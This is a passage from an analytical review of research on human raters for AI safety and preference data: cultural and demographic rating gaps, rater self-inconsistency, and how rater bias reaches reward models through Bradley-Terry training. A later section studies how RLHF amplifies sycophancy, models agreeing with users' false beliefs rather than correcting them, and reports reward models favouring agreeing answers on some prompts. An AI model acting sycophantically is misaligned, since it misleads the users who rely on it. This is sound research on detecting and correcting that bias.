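Comparing raters across countries requires datasets that record where the raters come from, and few do. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight suitable datasets with both demographic and geographic details about their raters. They used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey, to assign each rater to a cultural zone. The map places countries by how traditional or secular their values are and by how much their people value survival or self-expression.

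Their model did allow for persistent differences between raters. They first estimated how much raters' average strictness varied after accounting for the items, then measured how much this variance shrank when the model also included the raters' demographics (age, gender and usually ethnicity) or cultural zone.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from culture | Further reduction from culture after demographics |
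|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | None* |
| CulturalFrames | Generated images | 379 | 4.4%* | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5%* | 1.7%* | 2.1%* |
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
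| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4%* | 1.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

*Not statistically significant.

The average reduction was 5.25% for demographics and 5.08% for culture. Adding culture to a model that already included demographics still gave an average reduction of 4.64%, so the two overlap little. But without the CulturalFrames dataset, the averages fall to 3.2% for culture alone and 2.7% for culture added to demographics. Raters from each culture judged a different set of images in that dataset, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the images.

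The table also shows that statistical significance is a poor guide to effect size. Demographics explained only 0.8% of the variance between raters in D3CODE, yet the effect was highly significant, while the 10.5% they explained in NLPositionality was not significant. D3CODE could detect a much smaller effect because it had more than eight times as many raters.

These percentages are shares of the variance between raters, not of all variance in the ratings, so they can't be compared directly with those from PluriHarms. If differences between raters again made up a fifth of the total variance, 5% of that fifth would be only 1% of the total. The difference between groups may still not be trivial. If two groups of equal size accounted for 5% of the variance between raters, the average member of the stricter group would be stricter than about two-thirds of the other group.

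Gaps between groups can also be much larger on particular items than on average. One comment in D3CODE began "Disgusting!" and asked how many decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with secular, self-expressive values found it offensive, but all five from countries with traditional, self-expressive values did. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one of four broad cultural groups would probably call it unsafe, and they estimate that about 10% of items in most of the datasets fit this definition.

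Some of that 10% is probably due to chance. If half of a population considers an item unsafe, two groups of five raters drawn at random from that population would differ enough to meet the definition about 30% of the time, with no cultural difference between them. Saakyan and colleagues' estimate falls to about 3% when they require stronger evidence of a split.

### Moral attitudes

Demographic groups may also be stand-ins for traits that affect the judgment more directly. D3CODE can help test this because its raters completed a questionnaire about their moral attitudes. Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed the data by randomly dividing the raters into two halves of similar make-up and fitting the same model to each. The model allowed for very many possible effects, including combinations of rater traits with text features, and pulled the small or uncertain ones towards zero.

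The only rater trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves was "care", the importance a person attaches to protecting vulnerable people from harm. Age, gender and country had no such effect. About half of the effects the model retained appeared in both halves. The rest appeared in only one, so a group difference found in a single pool of raters may not appear in another.

Maurer and colleagues also examined a dataset of hate speech and one of offensive Reddit comments. No rater trait had a detectable effect by itself in either dataset. Earlier researchers had found demographic effects in the Reddit data, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that these may have disappeared because their own model accounted for persistent differences between individuals. PluriHarms' model of rater traits did not account for those differences.

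Demographics could still matter in D3CODE. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone explained 5.2% of the variance between the dataset's raters. Maurer and colleagues designed their model to discard weak effects. It also included moral attitudes and country together, so the effect attributed to "care" may include part of a difference between countries.

Roughly 40% of the effects that survived in D3CODE were combinations of a rater trait with particular wording. For example, women may give higher ratings than men to comments that contain slurs about prostitution. In the hate speech data, the effect of age depended on ideology. Older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger ones, but the pattern was reversed among liberals, so an average across all older raters would hide both patterns.

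If moral attitudes affect ratings more than age or gender do, a company could match its rater pool to the census by age and gender and still have a skewed pool. For example, people who sign up to rate offensive comments might care more or less than average about protecting others.

### Would random groups do as well?

Sorting raters into groups can make disagreement appear to shrink even when the groups are meaningless. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) trained models to predict a label from the item and the rater's group. For DICES-990, they defined 14 groups by traits such as age, ethnicity and location, which they treat as stand-ins for values.

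Parappan and Henao measured prediction by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.76, against 0.66 for a model trained only on majority labels and 0.70 for one that modelled each rater separately. Two other methods scored 0.71 and 0.73 using the same groups, so their method's advantage over those two comes from how it was trained rather than from the information in the groups.

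Parappan and Henao also test whether their groups capture something systematic by calculating how much disagreement falls once they divide the labels into those groups. Some fall is inevitable, even with random groups. If every rater were a separate group, no group would contain any disagreement, and larger groups have the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose 60 people rate a conversation and 60% of them call it unsafe. Random groups of three will be unanimous about 28% of the time, and random pairs about 52% of the time. Dividing the 60 raters at random into 14 groups removes, on average, 22% of the variance in their labels.

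One could check for this by repeatedly shuffling the raters among groups of the same sizes and testing whether the real groups reduce disagreement more than the shuffled ones do. Testing predictions on new labels is a better safeguard than counting disagreements, but it is incomplete if the same raters supplied the training labels, because even a random group of a dozen people has an average strictness that a model can learn and use. None of the methods that Parappan and Henao compared on DICES-990 used random groups, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from age, ethnicity and location.

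### Why a small share of variance can matter

A group difference that explains 2% or 3% of the variance barely helps predict one person's rating, but it can still affect a trained model. Individual differences average out over the many labels used in training, while the group difference remains.

Suppose two groups of equal size rate an answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. Their averages differ by 10 points, and the standard deviation within each group is 30 points. Group membership then explains only 2.7% of the variance. Now suppose the stricter group makes up half the population but 70% of the rater pool. The pool's average will be 2 points higher than the population's. This is hard to detect with 100 raters, because individual differences alone would typically move the average by about 3 points. With 10,000 raters, they would move it by only about 0.3 points, but the 2-point error would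 remain.

How much a skewed rater pool shifts the results depends on both the degree of skew and the gap between groups, so a real gap can have little effect. In the toxicity example above, women and men differed by four points. If men made up 70% of the raters instead of half, the share calling the answer toxic would fall by only 0.8 points. In the example about emotional awareness, leaving Black raters out of a pool meant to represent a population that is 13% Black would lower the share by about 1.2 points. Shifts this small would seldom change a majority label unless raters were already almost evenly divided.

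Larger effects are likely when a pool leaves out most of the people it is supposed to represent. A company that hires all its raters in one country and serves another gets the full difference between the two countries' ratings. Larger effects are also likely on items like the comment about the Catholic Church, where the label could depend entirely on which group the company asked.

### The missing comparison

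To support the claim that bias enters mainly through judgment-heavy criteria, a study would have to show that the same raters have smaller group gaps on objective criteria than on toxicity or harm. None of these studies tests that. All five of Ali and colleagues' criteria call for judgment. Helpfulness, defined as clarity, completeness and relevance, is arguably the closest to objective. It showed no significant gap by gender, politics or ethnicity, but its age gap was the largest in the survey.

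Gaps between groups of raters can change with the question, even when the raters and items stay the same. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025, *Just a strange pic*) asked 637 people how harmful they found generated images and how harmful others would find them, neither of which a rater could look up. People expected the images to be more harmful to others than to themselves, by a margin that varied between demographic groups.

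The DICES data could support a closer comparison. The same raters judged whether a conversation contained unfair bias and whether it contained misinformation, which the instructions described as theories that are "demonstrably false or outdated". Aroyo and colleagues focused on the overall safety rating, but they released the separate answers. If gaps by age or ethnicity were much smaller for misinformation than for bias, the claim would gain some support. The comparison would still be imperfect if raters didn't check the theories, since what seems plausible may well depend on politics or education.

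A cleaner experiment would have a large and varied pool judge dates and sums as well as tone, and require every rater to look up the facts. If groups of raters differed on tone but not on dates, the difference would come from their judgment. If they also differed on dates, perhaps because some groups checked more carefully, a skewed pool could bias the objective labels too.

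## Does disagreement show different values or unstable answers?

Raters who disagree about tone may each hold a settled view, or some may be answering almost at random. In the Swiss example, one rater took answer B's joke as a sneer. If that rater would say the same next week, a majority label could erase a real point of view that a company may want to represent. But a rater who would find the joke friendly next week has no settled view to represent, and the company would do better to improve how it asks.

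*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for treating different labels as plausible alternatives. It uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The causes it lists include ambiguous items and uncertain raters as well as real differences of opinion, so labels can vary for good reasons unrelated to values.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same ratings. Li and colleagues treat the disagreement in PluriHarms as a sign that people see harm differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use those ratings and PRISM's to argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that many labels don't record preferences at all. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement on prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm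 mentions most often. Either account could explain this, because people with different values would disagree about such a prompt and a person with no firm view would give unstable answers to it.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues start from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but replied anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters do this too, and sort labels into four kinds.

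| Kind | What lies behind the label | One rater's scores for the same answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question |
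| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | Train on it |

A constructed preference can still be useful. If a rater chooses A over B 75% of the time, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably learn this as a weak preference. They object when the choice depends on the wording or on which answer came first.

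Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Suppose a user has lost their job and asks how to tell their parents. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean easy to act on. Each may choose a different answer and stick with it every time. They might agree about which answer is the most informative and which is the kindest, and differ only about which quality they were supposed to rate. Giving each rater a personalized model would treat a vaguely worded form as a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks cannot detect this problem.

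*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its 1,500 participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They could apply their own values, but also their own definitions of "good", so disagreement between them could reflect either.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

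In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. A rater could have counted as inconsistent for scoring "Jacob Zuma" low and the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa high, because the prompt was the same. The paper's appendix also gives a very different rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. That is closer to its finding that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, but a higher rate is no more informative if many of the answers differed.

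The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 raters' scores for just seven pairs of prompts. By Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis, four of these pairs should receive different scores. In one pair, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils, which the researchers considered more invasive. Across these four pairs, there were about 106 cases where a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The 35.7% therefore includes many cases where raters noticed a real difference.

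The two prompts in each of the other three pairs make the same request in different words, so these pairs are a cleaner test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for requests to reverse-engineer an app, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one rater scored the two prompts 100 and 0.

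The averages suggest that the app and reactor prompts had different problems. The two app prompts had almost the same average score, so individual raters' swings largely cancelled out. The reactor prompt that mentioned "ignoring alarms" averaged 15 points more than the one that asked to "maximize reactor power output". Perhaps the alarms frightened people, or the prompts weren't quite equivalent, since maximizing power sounds more like an engineer's ordinary goal. Adding raters would help average out the swings on the app prompts, but it wouldn't remove the difference between the reactor prompts.

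### The 44 identical repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people score an identical answer differently. The 57% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are non-attitudes. The repeats seem to have arisen by accident, when the same exchange came up more than once for one person, and the paper doesn't report how much time passed between them.

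The non-attitudes also don't support the paper's claim that such failures are common in judgments about values. Eighteen of the 25 concerned greetings, thanks and other pleasantries, and the other seven concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved values, and none of those was a non-attitude. The classification made this result likely, because the researchers looked for non-attitudes where they couldn't imagine a reasonable preference about the content. They acknowledge that another team might classify borderline cases differently.

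### Are consistent raters stricter?

The paper claims that inconsistency pushes harm labels in one direction, which would mean that its effects don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. They treated a low ratio as evidence of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as evidence of weak or absent ones.

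But the ratio doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. PluriHarms' prompts range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores to prompts on the same theme. A rater who carelessly gave 95 to every prompt that mentioned children would look perfectly consistent.

The ratio can also make lenient raters look inconsistent. Suppose there are five mild prompts and five about crime, all of them worse than the mild ones. A strict rater gives every crime prompt 100 and every mild one 0. A lenient rater gives 100 to the two worst crime prompts and 0 to everything else. Both would give the same scores if asked again, but for crime the strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.7. A gap like the 13-point one could therefore appear even if every rater were stable. The example doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the measure, because with milder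 themes the difference could go the other way.

Ghafouri and colleagues' own statistical model gives another reason for doubt. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio, while differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. The ratio may therefore depend more on the prompts than on the raters.

In the same model, age, education, politics, ethnicity and the other included rater traits did not predict the ratio. To the extent that the ratio measures instability at all, a company couldn't reduce that instability by hiring raters from a particular group.

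Filtering also has smaller effects than the paper's abstract suggests. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. According to the abstract, filtering also flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent ones. Together these make 28, or almost 19%, but removing the less consistent raters accounts for only 17, or 11%.

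Some labels would flip no matter which raters a company removed. If the share of raters who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly across prompts between 10% and 90%, dropping a random half of 100 raters would flip about 5% of the labels. The 11% is higher, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better. Filtering by this ratio removes lenient raters more often than strict ones. If their leniency is a settled view, filtering meant to improve quality skews the rater pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

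### How often people agree with themselves

Planned retests give a better estimate of instability. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people in the United States to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four tasks, and earlier raters had disagreed about every text.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
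| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Raters contradicted themselves on about 26% of the labels and one another on about 33%. If they had all had the same leanings on each text but wavered in their answers, they would have contradicted one another as often as themselves. Wavering alone could therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement. The remaining quarter would reflect lasting differences between raters, possibly in their values or in how they understood the task.

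By the same calculation, lasting differences made up about 19% of the disagreement over offensive language and 34% of the disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another. If lasting differences came mainly from values, one would expect the share to be larger for offensive language. These shares are rough, because there were only 16 raters, and anyone who remembered their first answers would have looked more stable than they were. Raters from several countries might also have shown larger lasting differences.

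People also change their minds about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Even so, slight preferences seem less reliable, which is a reason not to weight them the same as strong ones.

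### More than one acceptable answer

People with stable views can still make unstable choices. Someone who is happy with both answers but has to pick one may pick differently next time, even though their opinion of each answer hasn't changed.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each answer to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of making them choose one. The 107 prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three raters judged them all. For 85 prompts (79%), more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three raters. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard other answers that a majority also accepted.

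Chua and colleagues use the year of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed only in 1963. Either date can be right, depending on what the rater means by Malaysia. Similarly, a rater from Vaud could defend 1959 as the year Swiss women gained the vote.

However, the 79% is about what random approval would produce. Raters accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer. A stricter test gives slightly better support. In 23 prompts, all three raters accepted more than one answer, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

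Chua and colleagues argue that raters weren't accepting answers indiscriminately, because those who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. But if a rater's own vote counted towards the majority, random approval would also produce high agreement. An answer that one rater accepted would need only one more vote for a majority, and would get it about 88% of the time.

The raters' written reasons are more convincing. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted another answer because it explained the tension between national identity and business norms. This sounds like a considered judgment, although people can invent reasons for a view they have just formed. Chua and colleagues didn't repeat any prompts, so they can't show that the views were stable.

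The setup may also have encouraged raters to approve answers. The researchers told raters that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept all three. One answer was meant to agree with the user, one to disagree and one to balance the two positions, but the models often gave similar, cautious replies. The researchers acknowledge that the study had too few raters to estimate what Malaysians in general think.

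Still, raters accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgments. A form that allowed only one choice would have made many of them reject an answer they found acceptable. Some disagreement in ordinary preference data may come from raters who would have accepted either answer.

### Stress that many raters share

Unstable judgments would do more damage if many raters changed in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could cause such a shift. They suggest raters who spend months reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to practical advice.

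A simple formula shows how much rater stress could bias preference data. Let *p* be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers an answer, *f* the share of labels that come from stressed raters, and *d* the amount by which stress changes that probability. The observed preference is *p* + *fd*. If *p* is 50%, a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress adds 15 percentage points, the observed preference is 53%. Collecting more labels would not remove this 3-point bias if the share of labels from stressed raters stayed the same.

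Raters who share an employer and a workload might also change their answers together, which would make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group were 0.1, they would provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the idea is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and plan an audit, but have no results. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters prefer comforting answers more as they see more distressing content, would require companies' private records. The planned pilot would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of one language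 model. It could show that the measurements work, but not that stressed raters caused any difference between the versions.

### What repeated and reworded items can tell apart

Few researchers check whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported doing so among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest rewording some items without changing their meaning.

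These checks can detect some causes of disagreement, but several others would produce identical results.

| Cause of the rater's choice | Same item again | Same item reworded |
|---|---|---|
| A settled view | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| An unusual but fixed idea of what "helpful" means | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| A reaction to particular words | Usually the same | Often different |
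| No opinion | Often different | Often different |
| Equal liking for both answers | Often different | Often different |
| Constant stress | Usually the same | Usually the same |

Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that retests could separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. They expected raters to disagree with one another on both kinds of item, but to change their own answers only on ambiguous ones. Two researchers then sorted the texts by hand as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and the categories they settled on did not predict whether raters agreed with one another or with their own earlier answers.

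Retests are also too imprecise to identify unreliable raters unless each person repeats many items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats, a rater who is consistent 75% of the time could easily score from 55% to 95%. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, where each person repeated 200 items, individual consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so 20 repeats could not have reliably distinguished those raters.

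Asking raters for their reasons can help where retests can't. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained their choices, and later judged whether their own and one another's explanations were valid. Some differences remained after this check, but many turned out to be mistakes. Explanations could also show that two raters mean different things by "helpful". Separate "both are fine" and "can't judge" options would distinguish raters who like the answers equally from those with no opinion. To detect the effects of stress, a company would also have to vary the conditions, for instance by showing raters the same item before and after several hours of distressing material.

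## How do raters' biases reach a reward model, and what else biases it?

A reward model turns many people's choices into one score for each answer. When groups of raters choose differently, the score reflects a mixture of their preferences, with each group counted in proportion to the number of labels it supplies. A skewed pool of raters can therefore distort the score.

### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

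The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share *p* of them choose A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds:

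score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Nothing in this formula depends on who the raters are. With several groups in the pool, *p* is simply the sum of each group's share of the labels times its preference for A. Comparing this with the result from a representative pool gives the error:

error from pool skew = sum over groups of (actual share − target share) × group's preference for A

The differences between the groups' actual and target shares always add up to zero, so if every group has the same preference, the error is zero no matter how skewed the pool is.

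Suppose 80% of the raters belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.7, and 20% to a group that prefers it with probability 0.3. The pooled preference is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the population's preference is 0.50, so the pooled figure is 0.12 too high.

Optimization can then enlarge the error. In the ideal case, a language model trained against these scores gives each answer with a probability proportional to

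original probability × e^(tilt strength × score)

The tilt strength rises as the penalty for moving away from the starting model falls. At a strength of 1, a model that began by giving A and B equally often would give A 62% of the time, which matches how often the raters chose A. The table shows the result at a strength of 4.

| Labels | Share for A | Score gap | How often the trained model gives A |
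|---|---|---|---|
| Even pool, every label | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Skewed pool, every label | 62% | 0.49 | 88% |
| Skewed pool, majority of three random raters | 67.7% | 0.74 | 95% |

Half the population leans towards B, but in the last row the trained model gives B only 5% of the time.

Now suppose A is right, B is wrong, and raters in both groups choose A 90% of the time. The pooled preference is then 90% however the groups are mixed, and optimization at the same strength would raise the share of right answers above 99.9%. Even if one group chose A only 80% of the time, the trained model would give the right answer about 99.9% of the time with either pool. A skewed rater pool distorts the model's answers most when the population is nearly evenly divided, which is more likely on questions of tone than on questions about dates.

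Real groups seldom differ by 40 points. The earlier examples based on the survey by Ali and colleagues had gaps of four and nine points. If two groups differed by nine points around an even split, the same skewed pool would move the preference by only 2.7 points, but optimization at a strength of 4 would still raise the share of A from 50% to 61%.

Differences in strictness may not matter when raters compare answers. If one group scores A at 4 and B at 3, and a stricter group scores them at 3 and 2, both groups would choose A, so combining their choices causes no error. Much of the evidence on group differences consists of average scores, and a gap in averages affects a comparison only if the groups also rank the answers differently. The risk is greater when developers build pairs from scores that different people gave, because a worse answer that a lenient rater scored 4 could rank above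 a better answer that a strict rater scored 3.

The algebra also treats each pair separately, while a real reward model estimates scores from features of the text. A shift in the labels affects the model only if it favors or disfavors the same kind of answer across many pairs.

A pool of raters with opposing tastes can produce preferences that no set of scores would match. Suppose 80% of raters like formality and 20% dislike it just as much. Each rater's scores for a formal answer and a neutral one differ by 2, as do their scores for the neutral answer and a casual one. The formal answer then beats the neutral one 73% of the time, and the neutral one beats the casual one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores that fit both figures imply that the formal answer beats the casual one 88% of the time. The true figure is 79%, because the raters who dislike formality nearly always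 choose the casual answer.

### Agreement with false beliefs

A skewed rater pool is harmless when all groups agree, but the groups may share a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces one such bias from raters to a language model. The paper studies prompts in which the user holds a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with the user in such cases rather than correct them.

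Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, so 60% becomes 0.41 and 40% becomes −0.41. If the average log-odds across all such pairs is positive, the raters are biased towards agreement.

If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for each pair equal the gap between the two scores, so agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones, on average, by exactly the raters' bias. If the preferences don't fit, the average score gap can differ from the bias and even have the opposite sign. But agreeing answers must still score higher on average if the bias is large enough compared with the misfit. For example, if all the preferences lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two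 percentage points on average, a bias above 0.22 in log-odds is enough. Raters would have that bias if they preferred each agreeing answer about 56% of the time.

Optimization is the last step. The change in how often the model agrees has the same sign as the covariance between agreement and e^(tilt strength × score) among the original model's answers. This covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of that exponential. When optimization is weak, the change is approximately

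tilt strength × *a* × (1 − *a*) × average score gap

where *a* is the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user. The product *a* × (1 − *a*) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time. The same biased scores would therefore have about a thirteenth of the effect on a model that already corrects nearly every false belief.

The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win doesn't determine whether optimization will make agreement more common. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are harmless, and raters prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are dangerous, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09 because the dangerous answers' near-certain losses outweigh the harmless answers' narrow wins. Very weak optimization would therefore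 make agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimization would make it more common, because the model could drop the dangerous answers and keep the harmless ones. A model that initially agreed half the time would agree 82% of the time at a tilt strength of 4.

Like the shared preference for confident answers, this bias can occur even when raters agree, and a perfectly representative pool would still pass it on. The criterion is also objective, since anyone can look up whether muscle turns into fat. The bias is therefore a clear exception to the idea that bias enters through criteria that rely heavily on judgment, although weighing truth against kindness does take judgment.

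Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An answer that agrees with the user can feel more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. The rater may also share the user's mistake, which is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as in PRISM. Shapira and colleagues expect that having the same person do both will produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

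To measure how often reward models favor agreement, they took factual questions from a public test of sycophancy and added either a hint about the answer or a challenge to the model's first reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three small public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models gave the wrong incentive there.

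The researchers then had a separate language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is roughly what one would expect from the definition of the score gap, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the gaps came from answers that a different model had been instructed to write. The language model also agreed with users more after reinforcement learning than before it.

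Some of the gap may reflect style, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, because the instruction to support the user may have made those answers warmer or more confident. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue, contained no false belief. More importantly, the experiments started with finished reward models and did not measure the bias of the raters behind them. They therefore support the claim that bias passes from the reward model to the language model, but the claim that it passes from raters to the reward model depends on the proof.

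A developer can correct a reward model's scores without knowing where the bias came from. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement. They have not tested the penalty, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

### Training models on one group's ratings

To find out whether raters cause a bias, researchers have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali and colleagues came close to this with the ratings from their survey. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one social group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers.

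| Groups whose ratings were compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the paper describes them as about three to five percentage points. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's ratings and using men's.

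The effects appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and which group rated emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. A company could therefore miss a bias if it tested its model on a quality its raters had not judged.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that differences between raters carry over into trained models, but Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which doesn't train a separate reward model. Both approaches rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model would probably pick up similar differences, but they didn't test this.

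Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge makes the direction of the effects hard to interpret. Conservative and Black raters had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps training on lenient ratings improved the models less. Those models may also have learned a different kind of emotional awareness that conservative or Black users would recognize but GPT-4o-mini didn't. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't show that it would agree equally well with each group. Testing that would require members of each group to rate the trained models' answers.

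Chance could also explain some of the difference. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their consistency shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model, but not that it would recur with other raters. Each answer had only about three raters, so the two groups in a comparison probably also rated partly different answers. Training models on random groups of raters would show how large a difference to expect from these causes alone.

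### Values from the pretrained model

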